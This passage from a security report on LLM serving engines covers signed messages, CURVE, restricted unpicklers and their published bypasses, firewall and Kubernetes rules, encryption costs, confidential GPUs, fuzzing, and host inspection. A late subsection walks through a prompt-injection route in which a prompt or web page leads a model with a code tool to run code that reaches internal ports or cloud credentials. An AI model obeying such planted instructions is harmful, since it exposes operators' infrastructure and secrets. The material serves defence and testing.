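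TensorRT-LLM had the opposite problem, because a missing key didn't stop communication. In a version of NVIDIA's *Source code for tensorrt_llm.executor.utils*, the program reads the key from the environment but creates the MPI client without passing the key to it. *Security Issue Fix cherry pick* (yibinl-nvidia, 2026) corrected this for release 1.2 in March 2026.

Two months later, NVIDIA disclosed a critical deserialisation flaw in the MPI server (MITRE, *CVE-2025-33255*, 2026). Corgea, a security company, links the flaw to this change. NVIDIA had fixed the original ZeroMQ flaw a year before. An operator who knew only that TensorRT-LLM "uses HMAC" could have overlooked the channels that didn't use it. An engine that requires signatures should refuse to start a channel without a key.

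#### Replayed messages and compromised nodes

HMAC doesn't prevent an attacker from sending a copy of a valid message. An eavesdropper could record the signed request to free blocks 512 to 514 and resend it after the prefill node had given those blocks to another user, and the message's authentication code would still be correct.

To prevent an attacker from replaying old messages, the sender can include a random session identifier and a counter in the signed bytes. The receiver then rejects any message from an old session, or with a counter no higher than the last one it accepted from that sender. The sender should also include the channel and the intended receiver in the signed bytes, or an attacker could copy a message from one queue to another. TensorRT-LLM's code stores an optional key next to the address of each of its five worker queues, so its developers can use a different key for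 each queue.

A compromised node is harder to stop because it holds the key. HMAC uses the same key to create and verify a code, so any worker that can check a message can also forge one. If messages still use pickle, an attacker on one node can sign a malicious pickle and run code on the others. In the SGLang discussion, kpham-sgl argued that HMAC would solve remote code execution at its root because an attacker would first have to read the key. This holds for an outsider, but an attacker who takes over any one worker can get the key from it.

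Digital signatures would stop a compromised secondary host from impersonating the primary. The primary could sign messages with a private key, and the secondaries could verify them with a public key that can't be used to sign. In vLLM's broadcast flaw, CVE-2025-30165, the attacker controls the primary itself, so no signature would have protected the secondaries, although a data-only message format would have.

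### CURVE and ZAP

With CURVE, ZeroMQ's built-in security, each machine has a long-term key pair, and the client needs the server's public key in advance. "Server" here means the side that has the CURVE server setting, which need not be the side that listens for connections. The handshake has four messages:

1. The client creates a temporary key pair and sends the public half, with a short encrypted block that only the real server can open.
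2. The server replies with a temporary public key of its own, encrypted so that the client can verify that the sender holds the server's long-term private key.
3. The client sends its long-term public key and a proof that it holds the matching private key.
4. The server confirms the connection, and from then on both sides encrypt and authenticate every message with the temporary keys.

Each later message carries a number that must increase, so an eavesdropper can't replay an old message into the connection. An attacker who later steals a long-term key still can't decrypt recorded traffic, provided both machines have deleted the temporary keys.

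Message 3 proves that the client owns some key pair, but not that the operator has authorised it. The server checks authorisation through the ZeroMQ Authentication Protocol (ZAP). The ZeroMQ library passes the client's address and public key to a handler in the server's program, which typically looks up the key in a list and accepts or rejects the connection. Without such a handler, the server accepts any client that knows the server's public key.

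*Transport security for kernels* describes an example from Jupyter, an interactive computing tool. A manager program generates a key pair and writes both keys to a connection file for the kernel, the process that runs the user's code. Clients need the public key to connect, so it serves as a shared password. Anyone who can read the file can therefore connect to the kernel, and can also use the private key to impersonate it.

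Jupyter leaves CURVE off by default. Its `auto` setting starts kernels without encryption if they don't declare support, while `required` prevents them from starting. CURVE also needs a ZeroMQ build that includes the cryptographic library libsodium. According to Jupyter's documentation, a kernel downgraded to an older version can silently fail to connect if its settings still declare support.

None of the engine fixes described here uses CURVE. The developers don't seem to have explained why, but the same practical problems probably play a part. An engine with ZAP would need a key pair for every node and a list of permitted keys that stays current as workers join and leave. Developers who already assume a trusted network have little reason to do that work, and an operator can encrypt the underlying network without changing the engine. HMAC is simpler when one process starts all the others.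 IPython's *security.md* describes both approaches for Python's parallel computing tools, with signed messages for unencrypted connections and CURVE as an option.

CURVE protects the connection but doesn't inspect the messages, so a compromised node with a permitted key can still run code on a receiver that calls `recv_pyobj()`.

### Restricted unpicklers

A restricted unpickler keeps the pickle format but limits which functions and classes a message can import. Programmers create one by overriding `find_class()`, the method the unpickler calls to import a function or class named in the message. The override can block dangerous names (a denylist) or permit only necessary ones (an allowlist).

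SGLang's `SafeUnpickler` combines both. zwang86 measured its overhead over 100,000 runs for each of four messages. It added 0.3 to 0.5 microseconds per message, an increase of 170% for a tiny message but only 4% for a list of 1,000 integers. The main objection came from kpham-sgl, who argued that attackers could always find another route through the permitted names, and that maintainers would have to keep updating the lists in response.

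A later flaw supports this view. According to the security company Mondoo, CVE-2026-15969 lets an unauthenticated attacker bypass the incomplete denylist in `SafeUnpickler` and run commands through an SGLang HTTP route for loading adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8.

Allowlists can also be too broad. When NVIDIA restricted the decoding of weight handles in TensorRT-LLM, it initially permitted every module whose name matched `^torch.*`. The pattern admitted all of PyTorch, including functions that load other pickles, and any other installed package whose name begins with "torch". Corgea reports that NVIDIA later replaced the pattern with a list of specific classes and number types.

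#### PickleBall

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates the allowlist from source code. The tool starts with the class that a library uses for its models. It finds the types of the class's attributes, then the types of their attributes, and continues until it finds no new types. For each class, it also looks for a `__reduce__` method and records the function that the method returns.

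The resulting policy separately lists the names a pickle may import and the functions it may call. The policies in the test allowed 767 to 1,816 imports but only 61 to 64 calls. If a pickle imports anything else, PickleBall substitutes an empty stand-in and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. A model can therefore still load when the blocked object is, for example, a leftover training setting.

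Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 84 malicious models and 252 benign models from 16 libraries. Other researchers had found 82 of the malicious models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the team built the other two to evade scanners.

| Tool | Malicious models blocked, of 84 | Benign models accepted, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan, a scanner | 75 | 236 |
| ModelTracer, a scanner | 44 | 252 |
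| PyTorch's weights-only unpickler | 84 | 157 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 |

PickleBall accepted 79.8% of the benign models, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's allowlist. Generating a policy took a median of 14 seconds, and loading a model took a median of 1.75% longer. PickleBall blocked all the malicious models, but they were not designed to defeat it, so this is weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who studies its policy. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions into something harmful, and leave this for further research.

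PickleBall was designed for model files rather than network messages. It needs to know the expected type before decoding, so it suits a socket that receives only requests to free cache, but not one that accepts almost any Python object. With network messages, an engine's developers control both ends of the connection, so they can test every legitimate message and should get far fewer false rejections than the 20% in the model test. However, rejecting a message would do more harm than rejecting a model file, since it could leave a request waiting, and an error from a stand-in might appear much later in the engine's main loop.

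The performance figures don't apply directly to engines either. Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall with Python's slower decoder, which is written in Python, but engines normally use the faster one, written in C. The difference hardly matters when loading a model once, but it could matter when an engine decodes thousands of messages per second. If developers know a message's type well enough to generate a policy, they can often write a schema for it instead, which removes the function calls altogether.

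#### Published bypasses

*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) describes attacks that defeat scanners and PyTorch's allowlist. The most successful attack replaces a module that the allowlist permits. The pickle then imports a harmless name such as `OrderedDict`, a standard Python class, but gets the attacker's code. This attack evaded scanners 63% of the time.

A model download can include extra Python files, so the attacker can supply the replacement module that way. A network message normally can't put a file on the receiving machine, so the attack threatens sockets less. However, releasealert.dev lists a flaw in SGLang's image and video component that lets a stranger write files wherever the server has permission to write. An attacker might be able to combine such a flaw with a permitted import.

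*PICKLEFUZZER* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) studied a weakness that affects scanners more than restricted unpicklers. Many scanners rely on a Python tool that lists a pickle's instructions and is separate from Python's two pickle decoders. Applegate and Kellas fed the same generated pickles to all three and found 14 differences in behaviour, four of which could hide a malicious pickle from a scanner. A restricted unpickler checks names during decoding, so it doesn't depend on a second program to predict what will happen. It is still unsafe if its list lets through dangerous names. *PICKLEFUZZER* cites earlier research in which 25% of the projects studied had written their own insecure unpicklers.

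### Which attacker does each repair stop?

The comparison below applies each repair to the request to free blocks 512 to 514, with three possible attackers. The outsider can reach the port but has no key, the eavesdropper can read and resend traffic, and the compromised node has whatever keys its normal work requires.

| Repair | Outsider | Eavesdropper | Compromised node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only format with a schema | Can't run code, but can free blocks | Can read and resend the request | Can't run code, but can free blocks |
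| HMAC with pickle | Stopped | Can read the request, and resend it if there is no counter | Can run code |
| HMAC with a data-only format | Stopped | Can read the request, and resend it if there is no counter | Can't run code, but can free blocks |
| CURVE without ZAP, with pickle | Can run code if they know the server's public key | Stopped | Can run code |
| CURVE with ZAP and a data-only format | Stopped | Stopped | Can't run code, but can free blocks |
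| Restricted unpickler | Can free blocks, and can run code if the list has a gap | Can read and resend the request | Same as the outsider |

The compromised node can free blocks in every row because it is allowed to send this kind of request. The prefill node can limit the damage by recording which decode node it assigned to r17 and accepting a request to free r17's blocks only from that node. To do this, it must know which node sent the message. CURVE with ZAP can identify the sender, as can a separate HMAC key for each pair of nodes, but a single HMAC key for the whole cluster can't. A compromised decode node could then free only the blocks of requests assigned to it.

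## How can the network between the machines be closed and encrypted?

An operator can protect the internal channels without changing the engine. A separate network and a firewall keep outsiders from reaching the ports, and encryption stops anyone on the path from reading or altering the traffic. Firewalls and encryption are harder to apply to the KV cache than to control messages, because RDMA bypasses the part of the operating system where most firewall and encryption software works.

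### Closing the ports of a two-node deployment

vLLM advises operators to block all incoming connections except those to the API server, and to let only trusted hosts reach the internal ports. Suppose one node does the prefill and another the decoding. Each runs a copy of the model on its own GPUs, and vLLM's NIXL connector moves the cache between them. A router on a third machine forwards users' requests.

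The machines share a private network with no route from the internet. The router's address is 10.0.1.5, the prefill node's is 10.0.1.11 and the decode node's is 10.0.1.12. An administrator connects from 10.0.1.9. The GPUs' network cards use a second network that only the prefill and decode nodes can reach.

| Channel | Port | Who must reach it | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP server, both nodes | TCP 8000 | Router | Allow 10.0.1.5 |
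| NIXL handshake, prefill node | TCP 5600 | Decode node | Allow 10.0.1.12 |
| NIXL handshake, decode node | TCP 5600 | Prefill node, but only with the multi-turn option | Block, or allow 10.0.1.11 |
| TCPStore, both nodes | TCP, varies | Processes on the same node | Block |
| KV transfer settings and data-parallel master | TCP 14579 and 29500 | No other machine | Leave on 127.0.0.1 and block |
| gRPC | Off by default | Nobody | Leave off |
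| Remote login (SSH), both nodes | TCP 22 | Administrator | Allow 10.0.1.9 |
| KV cache | RDMA | The other node's GPU cards | Restrict at the switch |

The operator has to move the prefill node's handshake from localhost to 10.0.1.11, because the decode node must connect to it. vLLM also recommends setting `VLLM_HOST_IP` to a specific address on every node. Neither setting restricts the TCPStore, which listens on all interfaces anyway, so the firewall has to close it. With Linux's nftables, the rules for the prefill node could look like this:

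```
table inet serving {
    chain input {
        type filter hook input priority 0; policy drop;
        iif "lo" accept
        ct state established,related accept
        ip saddr 10.0.1.5 tcp dport 8000 accept
        ip saddr 10.0.1.12 tcp dport 5600 accept
        ip saddr 10.0.1.9 tcp dport 22 accept
    }
}
```

`policy drop` discards every packet that no later line accepts, so it blocks access to the TCPStore even though its port number changes. If the engine runs in a Docker container with published ports, traffic to those ports goes through the `forward` chain instead, which needs its own rules.

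The rules are looser if the two nodes share one model through pipeline parallelism. The workers then have to reach each other's TCPStore and other ports that vary from run to run, so the simplest rule is to allow all TCP traffic from the other node's address. This blocks outside machines but leaves each node open to attack from the other.

Outgoing connections need rules too, since LMDeploy's engine fetched the malicious pickle by connecting to an address an attacker supplied. In this deployment, the decode node needs to open connections only to port 5600 on 10.0.1.11 and to a few services such as name lookup.

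A user may also be able to reach the closed network through the engine, because vLLM can download an image from a URL in a prompt, and that URL could point to an internal service. The option `--allowed-media-domains` limits downloads to listed sites, and `VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS=0` stops a listed site from redirecting the engine elsewhere. The router should forward only the paths that users need, because vLLM's API key doesn't protect commands such as `/pause`.

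### Kubernetes policies and their gaps

Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods, and by default every pod accepts connections from every other. An operator restricts them with a NetworkPolicy, which selects pods by their labels and lists the allowed connections. This one expresses the prefill node's rules for the router and the decode node:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
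metadata:
  name: prefill-ingress
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {role: prefill}
  policyTypes: [Ingress]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels: {role: router}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8000}
  - from:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels: {role: decode}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 5600}
```

Once a policy selects a pod, other pods can connect to it only if at least one policy allows the connection. A second, broader policy can therefore open a port that the first leaves closed. If a rule names both a namespace (a named section of the cluster) and a pod label in one list item, a pod must match both. An extra dash splits them into two items, and the rule then admits every pod in that namespace.

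Kubernetes' *Network Policies* lists several cases in which a correct policy doesn't protect a pod:

- The cluster's network plugin has to enforce policies. With a plugin that doesn't, Kubernetes accepts the policy but it has no effect.
- A pod that starts before the plugin has processed a new policy may run unprotected for a while.
- Some plugins may leave existing connections open when a policy changes. An engine's ZeroMQ connections can last for days, so restarting the pods after a change is safer.
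- Traffic from the pod's own node is always allowed.

A bug report for OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, shows the last case in practice. A tester blocked all traffic to a pod and then pinged it from two pods that used their nodes' own networks. The ping from the pod on the same node as the target got through, but the ping from the pod on another node did not.

Those two pods used host networking, in which a pod shares the node's address instead of getting its own. Operators often choose it for serving engines because it gives the engines simple access to the node's network cards. Most plugins can't tell such a pod's traffic from the node's, so they ignore the pod when they match labels. If the prefill pod used host networking, the policy above would probably not apply to it, leaving its TCPStore open on all of the node's interfaces. If only the decode pod used it, the rule for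 port 5600 would not match that pod, so the operator would have to allow the decode node's address, which would also admit every other program using that address.

Cilium, a widely used plugin, has a separate kind of policy that selects nodes and covers their host-networking pods. Cilium's *Host Policies* explains that the operator must first turn on the host firewall.

A NetworkPolicy leaves a wider gap when pods use RDMA. Red Hat's *Configuring RoCE networking for distributed LLM deployments* describes pods that exchange KV cache through NIXL over RoCE, the Ethernet form of RDMA. The pods have a secondary network for this, often through SR-IOV, which makes one physical card appear as several so that each pod gets its own. A NetworkPolicy normally applies only to a pod's main network. Even a plugin that also covered the secondary network could not filter RDMA packets in the kernel, because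 they bypass it.

The policy above can therefore block the NIXL handshake but leave the path to the cache open. To close that path, the operator has to separate the cards at the switch, with a virtual network (VLAN) on Ethernet or a partition on InfiniBand.

### What TLS, IPsec and network cards encrypt

A firewall identifies a machine by its address, which an attacker on the same network may be able to forge, and it doesn't encrypt the traffic. Some operators must meet FIPS, the US government's standards for approved cryptography. The vLLM project states that its internal channels can't satisfy a FIPS requirement for data in transit on their own, and that "network isolation alone is not cryptography". These operators have to add encryption outside vLLM, with either a mutual TLS proxy or IPsec, and the software or hardware that does the encryption must be FIPS-validated.

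TLS is the protocol that protects web traffic. In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates, whereas on the web usually only the server does. A proxy on each machine can add it to an engine that doesn't support it:

1. The decode engine connects to the proxy on its own machine.
2. This proxy opens a TLS connection to the proxy on the prefill node. Each proves that it holds the private key for its certificate.
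3. The prefill node's proxy checks that the certificate belongs to the decode node and passes the bytes to the engine at 127.0.0.1.

The NIXL handshake can then stay on localhost. This setup is simple for a fixed port but awkward for engines that send each other addresses and connect to them directly. A service mesh, software that manages such proxies across a cluster, can redirect those connections automatically. The firewall is still needed because a TCPStore that listens on all interfaces also accepts connections that bypass the proxy.

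IPsec works at a lower level. The operating system's kernel encrypts every IP packet between two addresses, whatever port it uses. This suits engines because it covers the TCPStore and ZeroMQ sockets, whose ports change, without modifying the engine.

Kernel IPsec doesn't cover RDMA, however. In an ordinary transfer, a program hands its data to the kernel, which builds the packets and can encrypt them. With RDMA, the program puts a request in a queue that the network card reads directly, and the card fetches the data from memory and builds the packets itself. An operator who sets up IPsec between two nodes could therefore see encrypted control messages in a test and not realise that RDMA still sends the cache unencrypted.

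Some network cards can do the IPsec encryption themselves. According to NVIDIA's *IPsec Packet Offload*, RoCE packets require this full hardware offload. It works on ConnectX-6 Dx, ConnectX-6 Lx, ConnectX-7 and BlueField-2 cards, but not on the plain ConnectX-6, and needs Linux 6.6 or later. The operator adds `offload packet` to the usual IPsec rules, and can then check the card's IPsec counters with `ethtool -S` to confirm that it encrypted the traffic.

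| Method | Fixed TCP ports | Changing TCP ports | RDMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS through a proxy | Yes | Only if the proxy captures every connection | No |
| IPsec in the kernel | Yes | Yes | No |
| IPsec in the network card | Yes | Yes | RoCEv2, on supported cards |

None of the three covers native InfiniBand, which doesn't carry its RDMA traffic in IP packets.

### The cost for a 2.6 GB cache

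Luo and colleagues say that caches almost always travel between nodes unencrypted because encrypting them would take too long. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that one processor core can encrypt up to about 13.9 GB/s with AES-256-GCM, a standard cipher that also detects changes to the data. At that rate, encrypting the 8,000-token cache from the earlier example would take 0.19 seconds, so the cipher alone doesn't explain the delay that Luo and colleagues describe.

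Getting the data to the processor and onto the network takes longer. In tests for *RoCE BALBOA*, all 16 cores of a server together encrypted only about 3.6 GB/s of RDMA traffic. Part of the delay came from how the processor waited for notice that data was ready, so better software might reduce it.

*RoCE BALBOA* describes a design that runs AES encryption in the network card. It kept up with a 100 Gb/s link and added 25 nanoseconds of latency. But it uses ECB mode, which encrypts identical blocks of data identically and doesn't detect tampering. This is a poor fit for a KV cache because repeated words have identical first-layer value vectors, so an eavesdropper could recognise and count the repeats without decrypting them. NVIDIA's example for its own cards uses AES-GCM, which avoids both problems.

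*Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* instead describes encryption in a programmable switch, also in ECB mode. Throughput was limited to 1.9 Gb/s because each packet had to pass through the switch ten times for every 16 bytes of data.

| Where the encryption happens | Rate | Time for 2.6 GB |
|---|---|---|
| None, on an ideal 400 Gb/s link | 50 GB/s | 52 ms |
| One processor core, cipher only | 13.9 GB/s | 0.19 s |
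| Experimental network card, 100 Gb/s link | 12.5 GB/s | 0.21 s |
| 16 processor cores, with RDMA | 3.6 GB/s | 0.72 s |
| Programmable switch | 0.24 GB/s | 11 s |

In the third row, the link, rather than the encryption, limits the transfer speed. A card that encrypted at 400 Gb/s would keep the time close to 52 ms, but there seems to be no published measurement of this for KV caches. NVIDIA warns of a possible bandwidth limit on ConnectX-6 Dx and BlueField-2 cards at 100 Gb/s or more, so operators should measure their own hardware before relying on it.

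An engine could hide much of the delay from software encryption by sending the cache layer by layer. One layer of this cache is 33 MB, which a core can encrypt in 2.4 ms at the full cipher rate. The model needs about 14 trillion operations per layer to process the 8,000 tokens, which takes roughly 7 ms on four GPUs that each sustain 500 trillion operations per second. A core could therefore encrypt one layer while the GPUs compute the next. vLLM's NIXL connector pulls the cache only after prefill, so with that connector the user would wait for the full encryption time.

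Tensor parallelism between nodes is a harder case because it needs many small exchanges for every token. An operator who wants the kernel or a proxy to encrypt these exchanges has to give up RDMA, which slows them down even before encryption is added. In *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026), an all-reduce of 8 KiB took 27 microseconds over RDMA and 143 over TCP. Llama-3.1-8B performs 64 of these per token, which adds up to 1.7 ms over RDMA and 9.1 ms over unencrypted TCP. The two-node deployment above avoids this delay because each model copy stays within one node.

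### What confidential-computing GPUs protect

Confidential computing protects a workload from whoever runs the machine. The engine runs in a virtual machine whose memory the hardware encrypts, and the GPU joins the protected area. Before sending any data, a customer can request a signed report of the software that the machine loaded. The protection between devices depends on the GPU generation:

| Path | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200) |
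|---|---|---|
| Processor to GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU to GPU over NVLink, inside one machine | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| Contents of GPU memory | Access control, no encryption | Access control, and accounts differ on encryption |
| Machine to machine | Needs separate encryption | Needs separate encryption |

Hopper leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for performance reasons, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). Chrapek, Copik and colleagues expected Blackwell to encrypt GPU memory but had no Blackwell GPU to test (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025). *CloakLM* (2026) reports that GPU memory holds unencrypted data behind access controls, because encrypting it would slow every read. The later account is more likely to be right. The difference matters mainly if an attacker can physically tap the memory chips.

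NVLink encryption slows most serving only slightly. Asad and Grunseid measured 11% to 18% less bandwidth for direct copies between B200 GPUs. All-reduce bandwidth fell from 185 to 156 GB/s, a drop of 16%, although they list it as 10%. For a large mixture-of-experts model, total throughput fell by only 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. The loss was larger for short answers, at 14% for 256 output tokens.

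Those tests used a single machine. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, so a cache sent to another machine has to go from the GPU to the processor, across the network to the other processor, and from there to the other GPU. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure this route, but they found that the encrypted path between processor and GPU carries about 10 GB/s. At that rate, the 2.6 GB cache takes 260 ms to transfer at each end, or about 65 ms if it is spread over four GPUs. In another of their tests, transfers to the GPU reached only 3.5 GB/s, so the delay could be much longer.

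Chrapek and colleagues cite a measured limit of 3 GB/s between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 GB/s between ordinary ones. At these rates, transferring the cache takes 0.87 seconds instead of 65 ms. The operator must still encrypt the network link, and Chrapek and colleagues cite an overhead of up to 90% for IPsec. The transfer time rises to about 1.6 seconds if this means that the transfer takes 90% longer, or to almost 9 seconds if it means that IPsec removes 90% of the bandwidth. Kernel IPsec does encrypt the cache here, because confidential mode rules out direct RDMA from the GPU, which would bypass the kernel.

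A newer standard, TDISP, should let a confidential virtual machine include both the GPU and the network card, which would make direct transfers possible again. Asad and Grunseid's system did not yet support it. TDISP secures the path between devices inside one machine, so the network card would still need to encrypt traffic between machines.

Confidential computing also does not protect against flaws in the engine. If the engine unpickles a malicious message, the attacker's code runs inside the protected area, where it can read the prompts and weights.

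### Limiting what a compromised node can do

A compromised node holds valid keys and its traffic passes the firewall, so the operator also has to limit what an attacker can do with it. The engine should run under an ordinary user account instead of root. An attacker who takes over the engine then needs a second flaw to change firewall rules or read other accounts' files.

vLLM's habit of copying the environment variables of the main process (the driver), credentials included, to Ray workers works against such limits. vLLM offers a way to exclude variables by name, in the file `~/.config/vllm/ray_non_carry_over_env_vars.json`:

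```json
["HF_TOKEN", "AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY", "REGISTRY_TOKEN"]
```

vLLM still copies any credential that the operator forgets to add to such a list, so it is safer to keep credentials out of the driver's environment and supply them through a secrets manager or a mounted file.

To stop other processes on a worker node from reading the copied variables, vLLM recommends running the driver and workers as different users, or in containers whose user IDs don't overlap. It also suggests mounting `/proc`, the directory that exposes this information, with the option `hidepid=2`. That option hides only other users' processes, so it doesn't protect two processes that share an account from each other.

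These measures do little if an attacker can submit work to Ray, because the attacker can then run code on the driver's node too. vLLM advises operators to turn on Ray's TLS authentication, which admits only machines with a valid certificate, and to keep Ray's client port and dashboard off untrusted networks. Ray's TLS protects Ray's own messages but not the tensors that NCCL sends between workers.

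An attacker can also bypass the firewall through shared storage. vLLM keeps compiled code and other files in a cache directory, `~/.cache/vllm` by default, and loads them without checking their integrity, even though some of the formats can run code. If several nodes mount the same directory, an attacker on one node can plant a file there for the others to load. Each node should therefore have its own cache directory that only the engine's account can write to.

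## Why do prompt tests miss these flaws, and what must be checked on the host?

Many security tests of language models send prompts to the public API and check the replies. Such a test can show that a model follows planted instructions, but the reply looks the same whether or not the server unpickles messages on another port. To find an open port or an unsafe decoder, an operator has to examine the machine that runs the engine.

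### What a prompt can reach

If an operator runs SGLang's image generation on port 30000, the broker that unpickles jobs listens on port 30001 in the affected versions. A tester could send 10,000 hostile prompts to port 30000 without connecting to the broker.

Prompts travel over some internal channels, including ones that use pickle, but the engine builds those messages itself and inserts the prompt as text, which the receiver decodes as text. To make the decoder call a function, an attacker has to write the bytes of the message, which a prompt doesn't let them do.

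The public API can expose a decoder through fields other than the prompt. For example, SGLang's option for custom token probabilities (CVE-2026-7304) decodes a function that the client supplies in a JSON field. A test that varies only the prompt leaves this field empty.

Most flaws in the software around language models are familiar. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, examined 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 and found no new class of coding error specific to language models. Code injection appeared 24 times, and unsafe deserialisation and command injection appeared 22 times each. In a sample of 100 advisories, prompt injection played a part in only 18. The counts are approximate because the researchers selected advisories by keyword, and 35 of the 295 concerned packages unrelated to language models.

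### GRIEF: testing many requests at once

A tester can find more flaws through the same API by sending overlapping requests. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRIEF, a fuzzer that generates large numbers of varied inputs for serving engines and checks for failures. Each input is a timed list of events, such as sending one request at 0 ms, sending another at 3 ms and cancelling the first at 10 ms. GRIEF changes the timing, adds or removes events, and joins parts of different lists. It uses measurements such as response times and cache activity to choose which lists to develop further.

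In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues reported 15 potential vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang. Developers had confirmed 10 of them, and two had CVE numbers. The paper's breakdown by type adds up to only 13:

| Failure | Found | Confirmed | Why a single prompt misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or broken isolation | 7 | 7 | It appears only when requests overlap |
| Severe slowdown | 4 | 2 | Other users' requests suffer |
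| Crash or hang | 2 | 1 | Each request is valid on its own |

By July, the count had risen to 16 vulnerabilities and four CVE numbers, while the number of confirmed vulnerabilities was still 10, according to the University of Maryland's *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems*.

In the slowdown test, eight clients used a vLLM server while a single attacker repeatedly sent one type of valid request, one at a time. Before the attack, the median wait for a first token was 12.1 ms. During the 47-minute attack, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server reported no errors. Zhao and colleagues call the attack "multi-completion", which suggests that each request asked for several answers. By default, vLLM allows up to 16,384 answers per request, though the project suggests a limit such as 64 or 128 for public servers.

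The crash occurred while SGLang was serving a model with two adapters. Triggering it took 53 events, including a burst of requests for one adapter while the cache was nearly full. SGLang accepted each of these conditions on its own. It also processed other requests before it crashed, so an engineer who replayed only the last request in the log would probably not reproduce the failure.

A later vLLM flaw, CVE-2026-54234, also takes several requests to trigger. It involves speculative decoding, in which the engine drafts several tokens with little compute and the main model accepts or rejects them. Tokens in a vocabulary of size V are numbered from 0 to V − 1, but certain combinations of requests made vLLM produce the number V. The engine later turned this into −1, and the worker crashed for all users. NVD's *CVE-2026-54234 Detail* describes these requests as legal at the front end, although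 Red Hat calls the workload malformed. The flaw affects versions before 0.24.0.

### A disputed finding

GRIEF's most worrying finding is also its least certain. In one test, a model correctly answered 87 to a school arithmetic problem when the request ran alone. When a particular kind of request ran at the same time, the model left out one of the numbers and answered 63. Each answer was the same in all ten trials. Zhao and colleagues attribute such errors to cache state left over from another request.

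GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, marks the flaw behind this test, CVE-2026-7141, as disputed and reports that the proposed patch didn't fix it. The entry quotes a third party who suggests a harmless cause. vLLM groups simultaneous requests into batches, and a different batch can change the order of the calculations and therefore the rounding. A tiny rounding difference can change which token the model picks, which then changes the rest of the answer.

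GRIEF has a check for this. It replays the request and looks at the first token that differs from the original answer. It then calculates

Δ = log p(replayed token) − log p(original token),

using the probabilities from the replay. If the probabilities are 0.49 and 0.48, Δ is about 0.02, and rounding could easily have reversed the choice. If they are 0.97 and 0.001, Δ is about 6.9, which rounding is unlikely to explain. GRIEF dismisses the difference if Δ is below a set tolerance and the original token is among the most likely ones.

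The arithmetic answers also stayed stable when an ordinary request ran alongside. This is only weak evidence against rounding, because the ordinary request may have produced a different batch shape. However, the wrong answers stayed exactly the same when the researchers replaced the attacker's text with unrelated text. If the attacker's keys and values had leaked into the victim's cache, different text should usually have caused different errors. Rounding could explain this result, but so could leftover data from an earlier request. Repeating the test with `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`, which makes results independent of the batch, would help settle the question.

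The University of Maryland also reports that one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session. This may be a different finding, because Zhao and colleagues write that the flaw they studied in detail doesn't behave like a direct leak of text.

### GRIEF also stays outside the internal ports

GRIEF sends its requests through the documented API, so it doesn't test what happens when a stranger connects to an internal socket. The SGLang version in the study, 0.5.10.post1, contained the pickle flaws in the image scheduler and the expert-parallel backup. The affected sockets open only with optional features, but even with those features on, GRIEF's requests would have gone to the API instead. Zhao and colleagues tested on single GPUs and say that distributed deployments may need additional work.

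Another small fuzzer changes the engine's internal state directly, for example by swapping cache blocks or altering the scheduler's queues. Its developer, botirk38, argues in *Fracture* that this reaches states that would take millions of API calls to produce. It may also produce states that no real request could, so testers would have to check whether each failure can happen in practice. This method doesn't test network access either.

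### From a prompt to an internal port

A prompt can reach an internal port if the model has a tool that runs code. As mentioned earlier, vLLM's demonstration tool runs model-written Python in a Docker container without network isolation. An attack could go through these steps:

1. An operator starts vLLM with `--tool-server demo` and makes the code interpreter available.
2. A user's prompt, or a web page that the model reads, contains instructions to run certain code.
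3. The model writes the code, and the container runs it.
4. The code connects to an internal service, such as a torch.distributed port or the address 169.254.169.254, where many cloud providers supply a machine's credentials.

Which services the code can reach depends on the container's network. With Docker's default bridge network, it can reach services that listen on all of the host's interfaces, unless a firewall blocks it. With host networking, it can also reach services that listen only on the host's 127.0.0.1. When the code contacts another machine, Docker normally replaces the container's address with the host's. If the decode node's firewall accepts traffic from the prefill node's address, it will therefore also accept traffic from a container on the prefill node.

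A prompt test can reveal this route only if the model agrees to write the code, and if it refuses, another prompt may still succeed. An operator can test this more reliably by opening a shell in the container and trying to connect to each internal port. vLLM advises production users to consider building their own sandbox with stricter isolation. They can switch off only the interpreter by leaving `code_interpreter` out of the list in `VLLM_GPT_OSS_SYSTEM_TOOL_MCP_LABELS`.

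### Inspecting the host

An inspection of the host has six steps:

1. List the listening sockets and the processes that own them.
2. Compare their addresses with the configuration.
3. Try to connect from another machine and from a container.
4. Search the installed code for unsafe decoders and trace which sockets feed them.
5. Compare the installed versions and settings with published advisories.
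6. Repeat the inspection with each optional feature turned on.

In this version of the earlier two-node example, the operator has not yet set up the firewall, and the prefill node at 10.0.1.11 also runs SGLang 0.5.9 for image generation. The operator has set SGLang's server address to 10.0.1.11 and its `broker_host` to 127.0.0.1.

#### Steps 1 and 2: sockets and addresses

On Linux, `sudo ss -ltnp` lists listening TCP sockets. Shortened to the useful columns, the output might be:

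```
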